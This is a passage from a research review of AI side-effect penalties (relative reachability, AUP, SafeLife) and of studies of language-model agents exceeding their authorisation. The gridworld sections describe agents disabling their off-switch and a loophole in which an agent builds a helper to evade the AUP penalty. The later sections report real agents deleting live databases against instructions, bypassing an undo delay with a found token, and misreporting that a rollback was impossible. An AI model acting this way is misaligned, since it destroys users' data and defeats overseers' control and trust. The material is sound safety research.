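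The inaction baseline can fail in the same way. Lindner and colleagues imagine an agent that takes over from a human driver while the car is moving. If the agent had done nothing after taking over, the car would have crashed, so almost anything the agent does looks harmless by comparison.

Rollouts add another distortion because they are computed as if the agent becomes idle after its next action. An agent considering a jump over a gap must predict what happens if it jumps and then makes no attempt to land. Lindner and colleagues suggest predicting what the agent would really do next.

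In the 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues reply that a baseline represents what happens by default and need not be safe. If a vase would have broken anyway, the agent did not cause it to break. This argument is reasonable for a robot that walks into someone else's room, but much weaker for an agent driving a car, because the passengers are in danger only if the agent stops doing the job they gave it.

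A designer could replace the inaction baseline with a sensible default, such as staying in the lane, but would need a different default for each kind of work. A commenter on Krakovna's post suggested training a simple policy that does what normally happens and measuring impact against that. That policy, like a quantilizer's base distribution, would have to be trustworthy in every situation the agent might meet.

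### The cost of checking every state

Relative reachability compares every state with every other, so the computation grows with the square of the number of states, as *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) notes. A room with 20 objects that can each be whole or broken has about a million states and a trillion pairs. Adding ten more objects multiplies the number of pairs by about a million. In the 2020 experiments, the exact method ran out of memory in the three-coin world, a small puzzle. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which introduced a more complex test environment, concluded that the measure needed more research before anyone could use it in large, changing worlds.

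The approximate method in the table above keeps a store of 100 states the agent has visited and samples ten at a time as possible later tasks. A small neural network estimates how hard each one is to reach. The method cut the side effects with three coins from 3 to about 1. That is a useful reduction, but the method can't sample states the agent has never visited, and rare, valuable states are probably the most likely to be missing.

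The agent also needs a suitable description of the world. If a state includes the position of every air molecule, the agent can never return to any state. Krakovna suggested on AXRP that the description should be as coarse as possible while still showing every difference people care about. Such a description might come from the features an agent learns while doing household tasks. Krakovna had not tried this, and it would bring human values back into a measure meant to need few of them.

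Waghmare and Sufi avoid the calculation by sorting 536 software tools into five classes according to how fully someone could recover from using them. Even this is difficult to do consistently. When one of the researchers reviewed 150 of the labels with an AI's help, the ratings matched those labels for only 75 of the 148 tools rated.

Fixed labels can also miss losses that depend on the situation. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026) describes "trap reads", in which looking at something prevents a change the agent will need to make later. By default, Waghmare and Sufi put a tool in the safest class if a trusted source marks it as read-only. A reachability penalty would count the lost option whichever action caused it, if the agent could predict the loss.

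## Attainable utility preservation: protecting the ability to pursue other goals

Relative reachability compares every state with every other, which is impractical in a large world. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) uses a small set of goals instead. It penalizes the agent for actions that change how well the agent could pursue those goals, even though nobody has asked it to pursue them. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli introduced the method in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019).

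Turner and colleagues treat writing an objective as a process with several rounds. The designers write a reward function, the agent acts on it, and the designers correct whatever went wrong. A mistake in the first round is tolerable if the agent can still do well under the corrected objective. But if a factory robot has already wrecked an expensive machine, the correction comes too late. The agent should therefore preserve its ability to pursue the correct objective, which nobody has written down yet. They hope an agent that stays able to pursue many other objectives will usually stay able to pursue the correct one.

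### The penalty for one action

The designer gives the agent a task reward R and a set of auxiliary rewards R₁, R₂ and so on. Qᵢ(s, a) is the total auxiliary reward the agent could expect if it took action a in state s and then did nothing but pursue Rᵢ, with later rewards counting for less. This is the "attainable utility" of that goal. If ∅ stands for doing nothing for one step, then

penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

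scale(s) = Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · penalty(s, a) / scale(s).

The comparison with one idle step is the stepwise baseline from the work on reachability. The scaling term is needed because the units of the auxiliary rewards are arbitrary. Doubling all the rewards doubles both the penalty and the scale, so their ratio stays the same. An action that leaves the agent unable to pursue any auxiliary goal has a ratio of 1, so it reduces the agent's reward by λ points.

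Suppose the robot with the box has reached the vase and must go through it or step around it. One auxiliary reward gives a point for each step on which the vase is whole, and the other gives a point for each step the robot spends at its charger. With a discount factor of 0.9, a point at every step forever is worth 10. The charger is four steps away, and either move takes the robot one step further from it.

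| Action | Vase goal | Charger goal | Penalty | Penalty / scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 6.56 | 0 | 0 |
| Step around the vase | 10 | 5.90 | 0.66 | 0.04 |
| Go through the vase | 0 | 5.90 | 10.66 | 0.64 |

With λ = 10, the penalty is 6.4 points for going through the vase and 0.4 for stepping around it. The direct route earns two more points for the task, which doesn't make up for the larger penalty, so the robot steps around the vase. If we count only the penalty for this step, any λ above about 3.3 gives the same result.

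### Why random goals can work

One of the auxiliary rewards in this example involves the vase, so the designer had already thought of it. More surprisingly, random rewards can also work. In their main experiments, Turner and colleagues made each auxiliary reward by giving every state a random number between 0 and 1.

They explain this by saying that the abilities to pursue different goals tend to rise and fall together. For example, someone who goes hiking can't get to the airport as quickly, whatever they want to do there. Spilled paint interferes with every goal that requires a clean floor.

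A rough calculation shows how this could apply to random rewards. If an action permanently rules out half of the states, each random reward has an even chance of losing its best state, which would lower its attainable utility. With five random rewards, the chance that none is affected is one in 32. This fits the experiments, where five were enough in a world with a box that could get stuck.

The same calculation suggests that random rewards give weaker protection in larger worlds. If distance doesn't matter, an agent that can stay in the best of ten states earns about 0.91 per step on average, and losing half the states lowers this to 0.83. With 1,000 states, losing half lowers the average only from 0.999 to 0.998, because some remaining state is almost as good as the best one. Relative reachability avoids this problem by giving the agent one goal for every state, but it takes much more computation.

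### Why gains in ability count

AUP penalises an agent for becoming either better or worse at its auxiliary goals. Penalising improvement seems odd at first, since people would not mind an agent becoming better at the correct objective.

This is because people must also be able to correct the agent. The off-switch test of relative reachability showed that an agent penalised only for losses may disable its switch. Being switched off reduces every attainable utility to zero, so AUP treats avoiding it as a large change. AUP also gives the agent no reason to switch itself off, because that would be a large loss.

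The same argument applies to power in general. Money, computing power and control over other machines would help an agent with almost any goal, so acquiring them raises many attainable utilities at once. Amodei and colleagues had earlier suggested penalising "empowerment", which measures how much an agent's actions can influence what it later observes. Turner and colleagues object that this measure depends too much on how the designer encodes the actions.

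Like relative reachability, the penalty also discourages useful improvements, such as mending a broken lift. The designer has to make the task reward large enough, or λ small enough, for these improvements to be worthwhile.

### Five small worlds

Turner and colleagues tested the method in five gridworlds, each with one possible side effect:

- **Options:** the agent can push a crate into a corner, where it gets stuck.
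- **Damage:** a person paces back and forth, and the agent can bump into them.
- **Correction:** the agent will be switched off after two steps unless it disables the switch.
- **Offset:** the agent earns its reward by rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, and can then put it back.
- **Interference:** a pallet is on its way to a person, and the agent can block it.

The agent earned one point for completing its task. The researchers subtracted two points from its performance score if it caused the side effect, but the agent did not see this penalty. Most versions of AUP could simulate the next nine steps with a perfect model of the world, while the "model-free" version had no model and learned only by trial and error.

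| Method | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Relative reachability | Passes | Passes | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| AUP | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| AUP, model-free | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| AUP, compared with the starting state | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes | Fails |
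| AUP, compared with never having acted | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| AUP, losses only | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes | Passes |

In the Correction test, an agent passes if it lets itself be switched off before it finishes its task. The version that counted only losses disabled the switch, as expected from the argument about gains. The version that compared the world with its starting state blocked the pallet. The version that compared the world with how it would have been if the agent had never acted put the rescued vase back on the belt.

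The table doesn't show that attainable utility is a better measure than reachability. The relative reachability agent counted only losses and compared the world with one in which it had never acted. Turner and colleagues expect that it would pass all five tests if it used the stepwise baseline and counted gains too. AUP's clearer advantage is computational, because it learns only one value function per auxiliary reward.

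The agent pushed the crate into the corner when λ was small and never went to the goal when λ was above 1. Reaching the goal ended the episode, which reduced every attainable utility to zero and gave a penalty of λ. The agent's net reward for finishing was therefore 1 − λ, which is negative when λ is above 1. Turner and colleagues used 0.67 by default, which left a net reward of only 0.33. They suggest lowering λ until the agent does something useful, although reducing it too much at once can skip the safe range.

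### Harm the agent could still prevent

The model-free version failed Correction because it looked only one step ahead. Suppose the agent's single auxiliary reward is one point for every step it stays on, with a discount factor of 0.996. If it disables the switch now, it can attain a discounted total of 250 points. If it does nothing now, it could still disable the switch on the next step and attain 249. The penalty is therefore based on a difference of 1, although the real choice is between staying on, for 250 points, and being off, for 0.

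The model-free agent left the off-switch alone only when λ was above 1. At that level, reaching the goal was no longer worthwhile, so the agent had no reason to stay on.

The same gap could affect ordinary accidents. If a robot leaves a bath running, its abilities hardly change, because it could still turn off the tap one step later. The bath floods because the robot doesn't go back to do it.

Inaction rollouts fix this, as they do for relative reachability. In the Correction environment, the robot is then running in one simulated future and off in the other, so the penalty is large. The exact length of the simulation made no difference in these small worlds as long as it covered the relevant events.

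A designer working in the real world would not know how long a simulation needs to be. Naiff and Goel list this as an open problem with comparisons of this kind. A simulation of nine steps would miss a bath that overflows after ten. A longer simulation needs a model that stays accurate for longer, but AUP's model-free version is attractive because it needs no model.

### Green cells in SafeLife

The five gridworlds have at most dozens of states, while SafeLife, a more demanding set of test environments, has billions. SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell on a grid lives or dies depending on how many of its neighbours are alive, and simple patterns can develop chaotically. An agent moves through this grid and can create or destroy cells. It can disturb a changing pattern just by walking up to it, because no cell next to the agent is born or dies.

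*SafeLife 1.0* had expressed the same doubt about using AUP in such worlds as about relative reachability. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, took up the challenge. A separate random number for every state would have taken far too long to learn from, so they generated a single auxiliary reward in three stages:

1. The agent moved at random for 100,000 steps. A neural network then learned to compress each picture of the screen into one number, from which a second network tried to reconstruct the picture.
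2. The researchers used that number as the auxiliary reward. For a million steps, another network learned how well the agent could pursue it after each possible action.
3. The agent trained on its task with the AUP penalty for 3.9 million steps, while λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1.

Nobody chose the auxiliary reward for its meaning. It was simply whatever number the first network had found useful for describing the screen.

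The side effect was damage to patterns of green cells, which did not affect the task reward. The researchers scored it by comparing the green cells at the end of each episode with how they would have looked without the agent. A score of zero was perfect, and disturbing one pattern typically added four. The table compares AUP with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, trained on the task reward alone.

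| Task | Side effects, as a share of PPO's | Task reward, compared with PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Create grey cells in marked places | 28% | Higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |
| Create grey cells, with more green cells nearby | 63% | Lower |
| Create grey cells while yellow cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |

AUP reduced side effects in every task, but by only a quarter in the second. With AUP, the agent also took about 780 steps to finish the third task, compared with 472.

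The researchers also tried penalizing the agent for every cell that differed from its starting state. This caused fewer side effects than AUP in the second and third tasks, where little changes unless the agent acts. But the agent usually earned less reward, and in the task with randomly appearing yellow cells it mostly earned none, because it wandered around instead of doing the task. AUP is more flexible because it penalizes reversible changes only slightly. Turner and colleagues prove that if the agent can make a change and undo it in at most k steps each way, the change alters the attainable utility of any reward between 0 and 1 by no more than (1 − γᵏ) / (1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With their discount factor of 0.97 and k = 3, this limit is 2.9, out of a possible 33.3. The agent could therefore push crates around with little penalty.

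The benefit varied with the levels. In a second round of tests on the first task, with newly generated levels, AUP earned 98% of PPO's reward and caused just over half as many side effects as PPO, rather than the earlier 28%. Side effects tended to increase as the agent trained on more levels, but for every number of levels tested, the worst AUP setting caused fewer side effects than PPO. When the final λ was 0.5, the agent became more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving.

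It is unclear why AUP worked in SafeLife. In the gridworld with the crate, it needed about five auxiliary rewards, and adding more reduced side effects. In the far larger SafeLife worlds, one was enough, while four or eight did worse. Turner and colleagues suspect that destroying patterns makes the agent worse at almost any goal, so one auxiliary reward is enough to detect the damage. They also suggest that the penalty may have guided the agent towards its task, since AUP sometimes learned faster than PPO. If so, some of the improvement may not have come from preserving abilities.

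The results also concern only one kind of side effect, and only the behaviour of the trained agent. The agent first learned for 1.1 million steps without the penalty. That is harmless in a game, but a factory robot would have to do this stage in simulation.

### A helper that the penalty does not count

AUP measures the abilities of one agent, so the agent might get around the penalty by giving power to another agent. Armstrong illustrates this in a forum post called *Appendix*.

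In Armstrong's example, a robot earns its reward when a blue button at the far end of a very long corridor is pressed. The corridor has teleporters along it, and any robot that reaches one permanently gains the ability to teleport anywhere, which represents becoming very powerful. The auxiliary reward is for standing on a red button, which the robot can reach only by teleporting. The robot's attainable utility for the auxiliary reward therefore rises when it approaches a teleporter and falls when it moves away. If the penalty weight is high, the robot zigzags down the corridor, always staying two moves from the nearest teleporter, so the penalty works as intended up to this point.

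Now suppose the robot has the parts to build a second robot. It stays two moves from a teleporter while it works, so its measured ability does not change. Once built, the second robot goes straight to the teleporter and jumps to the blue button. The first robot then stands still, so it incurs no penalty under the stepwise baseline. The plan is worthwhile if walking to the button would take at least three turns longer than building the helper.

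The helper could also carry the first robot to the red button, which ought to count as an increase in the first robot's ability. But the first robot can program the helper to do this only on request, and to take exactly as long as the first robot would have taken alone. The first robot never makes the request. The penalty depends on what would happen if the first robot switched to its auxiliary goal, so the helper can be programmed to respond to that switch in whatever way keeps the penalty at zero, and the penalty does not restrict what the helper does otherwise.

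Naiff and Goel conclude that the trick defeats limits on gaining ability but not limits on losing it. AUP therefore still gives some protection to things like vases, but the part meant to discourage gaining power is undermined. Even that protection is doubtful with the stepwise baseline, because once the helper is running, the agent can stay idle and avoid any further penalty. Naiff and Goel add that the agent could also persuade a person to act for it, without building anything. Measures that describe the world itself, such as Armstrong and Levinstein's long list of variables, are less vulnerable because they include changes regardless of which agent caused them.

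One possible fix is to use the agent's own task reward as the only auxiliary reward. The agent has an incentive to gain power because power helps with its task, so penalizing it for becoming better at the task should remove that incentive. A helper that left the agent's ability to earn that reward unchanged would have to be useless for the task.

However, the agent can avoid a penalty that compares its action with one idle step. Suppose it programs the helper to first hold the agent back for one turn if finished on time, but to start work immediately if finished a turn late. Continuing to build and pausing for a turn then lead to the same expected reward, so the agent incurs no penalty for building. Once the helper exists, the agent does nothing and again incurs no penalty.

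Another repair would count the abilities of every agent, including any helpers. This closes the gap but gives the agent a reason to keep people from becoming more capable. To avoid that, the penalty would need to treat helpers differently from people. It might also need to cover helpers that don't look like agents, such as a machine that follows a fixed program.

The agents in the gridworlds and SafeLife could not build such a helper, so the argument does not count against those results. But it is a strong objection to relying on AUP for a very capable system, which could write the necessary program or start a copy of itself. A commenter on Armstrong's post considered this the main open problem in measuring impact. Turner's 2022 dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, presents AUP as a way to reduce an agent's impact and acknowledges that it offers no method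 that reliably prevents agents from seeking power.

### The agent's abilities and other people's

An agent can harm people without changing what it can do itself. Suppose an AI system copies a family's photographs to its own storage and then deletes the originals. The family can no longer look at the photographs, but the system can still do everything with them that it could before. AUP with auxiliary rewards about photographs might therefore give a penalty of almost zero.

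Naiff and Goel argue that this problem becomes worse as agents become more powerful, because a powerful agent has so many ways to achieve any given goal that it can do great damage and still keep all its measured abilities. They also object that AUP confuses the size of a change with its effect on how much reward the agent could obtain. A very large change may leave that amount the same, for instance if it destroys one way of reaching a goal and creates another.

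Choosing the auxiliary rewards more carefully should help. Turner and colleagues imagine training a robot first to handle vases, then to clean, and then to make products with factory equipment. If the robot later receives a more ambitious task, these earlier skills can serve as its auxiliary goals. It would be penalized for anything that affected vases, cleanliness or the equipment, without designers having to list particular accidents. This makes sensible use of what designers already know, but it protects only what the earlier tasks depended on. It also gives up some of the appeal of a measure that needs no information about what people value.

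### Reward as a training signal

Turner later added a warning to the online summary of *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*. The summary treats reward functions as specifying an agent's goals, which Turner now considers a serious misconception about how AI works. Turner now thinks a reward is closer to a setting for how strongly each experience changes the network. Training with a reward shapes the system's behaviour, but it does not necessarily make that reward the system's goal.

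An agent trained with the AUP penalty may therefore learn to walk around green cells without learning to keep its options open, and it could behave differently in a new kind of world. It may also never look for the gap that Armstrong found, since that argument assumes an agent that searches for the plan with the highest R_AUP. The planning agents in the gridworlds did search this way, so the older description of agents as maximizing R_AUP fits them better than it fits the trained networks in SafeLife.

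In the same summary, Turner was encouraged that AUP had worked in complex environments with less engineering than expected, but remained somewhat pessimistic about applying impact penalties directly to artificial general intelligence.

### From game agents to language models

AUP is harder to apply to language-model agents, because they can produce almost any text or command and nobody has a precise list of the states they might reach. Some recent work keeps the idea of preserving attainable utility but changes the parts of the method that depend on a small set of actions and states.

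*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), by Overman and Bayati, replaces the attainable utilities with scores from any set of evaluators, such as smaller language models. It penalises an action when its scores differ from those of a cautious default. The penalty's weight rises after an observed harm and falls after safe actions, which keeps the long-run rate of harm close to a target the user chooses.

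*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) includes a version of AUP based on the agent's beliefs as one of five objectives. The others are deferring to people, keeping the off-switch usable, telling the truth and doing the task. The objectives are strictly ranked, with the task last, so no amount of task reward can outweigh a higher objective. Developers therefore don't need to find one λ that balances impact against usefulness. They would still have to train a network to measure each objective, however, and Nayebi acknowledges that errors in these measures remain the main unsolved difficulty.

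A simpler penalty covers only harms that someone has already identified. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studies language-model agents that do favours for one another, sometimes at the expense of an absent team. Penalising favours that harmed that team reduced the rate of harm from 43.9% to 24.1% in cases designed to tempt the agents into causing it. The share of favours the agents granted also fell, from 77.5% to 70.5%. A side-effect penalty can therefore change how these agents behave, but the experiment does not test AUP's central claim that protecting unrelated goals also prevents harms nobody has listed.

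According to *Small agents should know what their tools do*, most work on side effects in language-model agents has tested finished systems instead of training them to avoid side effects. Such tests can show which unrequested changes the agents make, and any penalty for language models would have to reduce those changes.

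## Coding and office agents that do more than they were asked

People usually give a language-model agent its objective in a sentence or two. A request to tidy up a folder leaves out nearly everything the agent should not touch, just as the reward for moving the box left out the vase. Many of these agents can run commands on real computers, so the things left out may include a company's customer records.

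### Two deleted databases

In July 2025 the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent made by Replit when it deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. According to Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025), this happened during a "code and action freeze", which should have prevented any change to live systems. The agent told Lemkin that he could not roll the database back, but he recovered the data himself.

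When questioned, the agent replied that it had panicked after its queries returned nothing. This is weak evidence about the cause, because a language model can produce a plausible but inaccurate account of its own behaviour, and this agent's claim about the rollback was wrong.

The second incident happened in April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Its founder, Jer Crane, described in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* how Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database and the backups stored on the same volume. The agent had been doing a routine task in a test environment when it found credentials that did not match. The outage lasted more than 30 hours, according to Euronews' *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9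 seconds* (2026).

Abdelwahab explains why nothing stopped the deletion in a post on the blog of Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. The agent found a long-lived access token on disk and used it to call an older part of Railway's API, which deleted data immediately. Railway's web dashboard would have allowed 48 hours to undo the deletion of the same volume. Railway later recovered the database.

Both agents had instructions that ruled out what they did, so neither case is a simple omission. Lemkin had told his agent not to proceed without approval. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026) reports that the PocketOS agent had instructions not to run destructive or irreversible commands unless someone explicitly asked for them. A longer list of prohibitions might therefore not have helped. Measuring how often agents exceed their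 instructions takes controlled tests, because two well-publicised incidents can't establish a rate.

### The folder with one important file

*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 500 harmless requests. In its main example, a user asks an agent to clean up a folder of five files. Two belong to a project and two are junk. The fifth, named ".env.old", looks like an outdated backup but holds the only copy of the credentials for a live system. A careful agent would delete the junk and ask about the rest. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted all five when it ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Three of the four products in the study deleted the credentials.

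A test that only checked whether the junk was gone would count these runs as successes. The cause could be ignorance rather than a bad objective, since an agent that never opened the file would not know what was in it. But the agent could have looked inside or asked.

The researchers count an action as overeager if the user did not authorise it, even implicitly, and it either changes something or reads sensitive data such as access keys. They logged each agent's commands, compared the files before and after, and used fixed rules to decide whether the agent had overstepped. Every scenario also had to distinguish a scripted cautious agent from a scripted reckless one. This requirement is sensible but seems to have been easy to meet, since the researchers rejected only five of 505 candidate scenarios, all of them duplicates.

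The study covers about 7,500 runs with six models. The table shows the share of runs with an overeager action for the three models tested in all four products. It also shows each product's task completion rate.

| Product | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax M2.7 | GLM-4.6 | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% | 74.8% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% | 73.5% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% | 71.6% |
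| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% | 69.9% |

OpenHands asks before it continues, while the other three are more permissive by default. The same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, overstepped in 1.1% of runs in OpenHands and 27.7% in Claude Code, so the software around a model can matter more than the model. OpenHands also completed slightly more tasks than the others, so doing less does not explain its low rates. However, it is the only product in the study that asks by default, and it may also differ from the others in other ways. The study also excluded OpenHands runs that timed out.

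Agents that overstep more often do not always do more serious damage. In Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 overstepped about twice as often as GLM-4.6 but had 14 of the most serious violations to GLM-4.6's 39. The rates are probably somewhat too high. When people rechecked 50 runs, they found no violations in the runs that the rules had cleared, but they also found nothing wrong in six of the 25 that the rules had flagged.

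### Stating the limits

Qu and colleagues also tested whether it helps to tell the agent what it may do. They gave Claude Code two versions of each of 76 requests, identical except that one stated the permitted scope.

| Model | With the statement | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

The effect is large, but it may not be typical. In the full set of 500 scenarios, the researchers also varied other features, such as the wording and the number of distracting files. Across those scenarios, the difference between requests with explicit limits and requests with none was only 2.6 percentage points for GLM-4.6 and 3.1 for MiniMax M2.7, and neither was statistically significant. When the researchers repeated the smaller experiment, MiniMax's rate without the statement fell from 21.1% to 6.6%. Stating the scope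 probably helps, but these results leave the size of the benefit very uncertain.

If the request in such a test spells out the limits, an agent can pass by following the text, so the test no longer measures whether the agent can work out the limits for itself. Ordinary users seldom state them, and someone who had forgotten what was in ".env.old" would not think to protect it.

### Two emails with the same subject

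Office agents have the same problem. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) introduces SABench, a set of 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task lists the changes the user has authorised. Any other change counts as collateral damage, apart from small bookkeeping steps such as marking a message as read after replying to it.

In one task, the user asks for a reply to a client's complaint about a software fault. Four of the 11 models sent the reply and then commented on an internal ticket about the same fault. The user hadn't asked for the comment, though some users might welcome it.

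The agents made at least one unauthorised change in 15.2% of 2,211 runs. The rate was 38.8% on tasks with an ambiguous request and 8.4% on the rest. For example, a user asks the agent to forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email, but Alice has sent two emails with that subject. The agents had instructions to ask a question in such cases, but often picked one of the emails anyway.

A model's success rate was a poor predictor of whether it stayed within limits. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 both had success rates of about 88%, but GPT-5.4 made unauthorised changes in 7.5% of runs and DeepSeek V3.2 in 23.9%. The paper's headline figure, that 12.8% of successful runs contained an unauthorised change, includes ambiguous tasks, which are always scored as successes because they have no goal to meet. On the clear tasks, the figure is 4.1%.

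People can also disagree about which changes a request authorises. Three people judged whether each of 106 possible changes was authorised, without seeing the benchmark's verdicts. They reached no clear majority on 28. On the other 78, the majority agreed with the benchmark 72 times.

In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) used 44 documented cases of agents exceeding their instructions to build 286 tasks. In one task, a user wants to know why a program will not compile and allows the agent to consult an online forum. The agent finds the answer but also posts the user's sensitive code on the forum.

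The researchers ran four models at two levels of reasoning effort in three agent frameworks, for a total of 6,864 runs. The agents acted outside their authorisation in 19.2% of the runs. The overall rate was nearly the same at low effort (19.3%) and high effort (19.1%).

The researchers also compared 91 pairs of tasks that differed in whether the unauthorised action would directly harm someone's safety or privacy. The rate of unauthorised action was 17.9% with such harm and 20.8% without it, not a significant difference. If a user asks an agent to suggest which emails to delete and it deletes only worthless promotional ones, it has still made a decision that belonged to the user, which a measure based only on harm would miss.

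### Why the rates cannot be compared

A fourth test gives much higher figures. In *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found that the most capable of their 13 models exceeded their authorisation in 43% to 61% of runs. The tests differ in several ways, so those models wouldn't necessarily overstep more often than the models in the other tests if all were given the same job.

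| Test | Tasks | What counts as a violation | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qu and colleagues | 500, coding | An unauthorised change, or reading sensitive data | 0.2–27.7% |
| *Task Success Is Not Enough* | 201, office work | Any change not on the permitted list | 15.2% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 286, ten areas of life and work | An action on a prepared list | 19.2% |
| Cao and colleagues | 648, seven areas | A tool call on a prepared list, including many that only read data | 43–61% for the most capable models |

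Cao and colleagues put a tempting shortcut in every task, and accepted a task automatically only if at least two of eight trial runs took one. They describe the result as a stress test, not an estimate of how often agents overstep in ordinary use. The most common violation was collecting too much data, such as searching a manager's mailbox for material to improve an email. SABench would not count this, because the search changes nothing.

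The overall rate also depends on the mix of tasks. About 22% of SABench's tasks are ambiguous. If half the tasks were ambiguous and the agents behaved as before, the rate would be about 24%. With no ambiguous tasks, it would be 8.4%. Counting only changes visible outside the user's workspace halves the observed rate, to 7.6%. Zhang and colleagues used newer models, and some of their tasks contain malicious instructions planted by a third party, which the other office test leaves out.

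Comparing agents within one test is more reliable than comparing them across tests, because every agent faces the same tasks and rules. Developers' own tests may not allow this comparison, since, as Qu and colleagues note, they cover one agent on a closed set of cases.

### Asking first

*Task Success Is Not Enough* tested two extra instructions on 115 of its harder tasks. One told the agent to stop and ask before sending anything outside the workspace or changing anything the user had not named. The other told it to list its intended changes before making them. Each cell gives the rate of unauthorised changes, then the task success rate.

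| Model | Usual instructions | Ask first | List changes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 18.3% / 95.7% | 5.2% / 79.1% | 13.0% / 91.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 25.2% / 93.9% | 12.2% / 80.0% | 20.0% / 87.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 24.3% / 97.4% | 7.0% / 84.3% | 13.0% / 95.7% |

Asking first cut unauthorised changes by 52% to 71% but lowered task success by 13 to 17 percentage points. Ambiguous tasks always count as successes, so the whole drop comes from the 70 clear tasks, where success fell by 21 to 27 points. The test ends when the agent asks a question. In real use, the user could answer and the agent could then finish many of these tasks, so some of the lost successes would be replaced by time the user spends answering. Listing the changes first lowered task success less, but the reduction in unauthorised changes was statistically significant only for Qwen 3.5 Plus.

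In the study by Zhang and colleagues, agents could consult a simulated user at any time, and did so before completing the task in 31.8% of runs. They exceeded their authorisation in 14.0% of the runs where they consulted the user first, compared with 21.6% of the other runs. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the model, framework, reasoning effort and type of task. This does not establish that consulting the user reduced violations, because agents may ask more readily in tasks where the limits are easy to notice.

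The simulated user also refused every unauthorised proposal. Real people may be less reliable. Someone who has approved many harmless requests may approve the next one without reading it, and Zhang and colleagues say their test does not capture this confirmation fatigue.

### Making actions reversible

After the two database incidents, Replit and Railway changed the systems that agents use on their platforms. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced an automatic separation between development and live databases, better ways to roll back changes, and a mode in which the agent can plan but not change the code. Railway extended its 48-hour deletion delay to cover deletions made through its programming interface.

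Unlike instructions, these changes do not rely on the agent to understand or obey them, but they must cover every route the agent could take. Railway already had a delay, but the PocketOS agent bypassed it by using an interface that ordinary scripts also used.

Some actions cannot have an undo period. For example, an agent cannot take back an email that someone has read. *Small agents should know what their tools do* cites research on a related problem, in which agents repeat an action because they do not know whether the first attempt worked. Leading models repeated the action in 56% to 74% of cases where the outcome was unclear. An idempotency key, a label that lets the receiving system recognise a repeated request, reduced the rate of repeats from 28% to 4%. The paper also mentions POLAR, a tool that blocks an agent's calls if their effects are hard to reverse.

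### Training agents on what their tools do

Developers can also train the model itself. *Small agents should know what their tools do* sorts software tools into four classes: those that only compute, those that read data, those that make correctable changes, and those that are destructive. Destructive tools include any that delete data, move money or reach other people. The agent must get the user's confirmation before using one. It fails the task if it changes anything outside the goal.

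The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on correct examples of office tasks. On a harder set of office tasks, violations fell from 0.15 to 0.003 per task, and the success rate rose from 52% to 81%. In an online shop whose tools the model had never seen, the success rate rose from 74% to between 79% and 83%, depending on the training data, but payments, cancellations and refunds without confirmation also rose, from 7 to between 24 and 37 in 547 tasks.

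The researchers suspect that the model had learned to rely on particular tool names when deciding whether to ask for confirmation. They then wrote each tool's class into its description and varied the tool names during training. Unconfirmed actions on the shop tasks fell from 24 to 19, but the drop was not statistically significant.

They also tried training on pairs of good and bad actions. One version made 5 unconfirmed destructive calls in the shop, compared with 24 for a model given the same amount of extra training without the pairs, but its success rate was 16.6 points lower. Larger models may transfer such habits better, since the smaller models in the study generally did worse on the unfamiliar shop. Still, the results suggest that testing only on familiar tools is not enough to judge this kind of training.

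### Repairing the damage

Prevention will sometimes fail, and the agent might then help repair the damage. In *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how people want agents to do this. They collected 1,130 comparisons between recovery plans for invented accidents. People tended to prefer quick plans aimed at the immediate problem over thorough ones, although the preference varied with the situation. Agreement between people who judged the same pair of plans was low.

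The researchers trained a reward model on these comparisons. An agent proposes several recovery plans and the reward model picks one, much as in best-of-n sampling. They tested this on 50 tasks, including restoring files and stopping malicious programs. Human judges rated the results 120 Elo points above those of the same agent without the reward model, and 45 points above those of an agent that used a written list of criteria. These gaps correspond to winning about 67% and 56% of direct comparisons.

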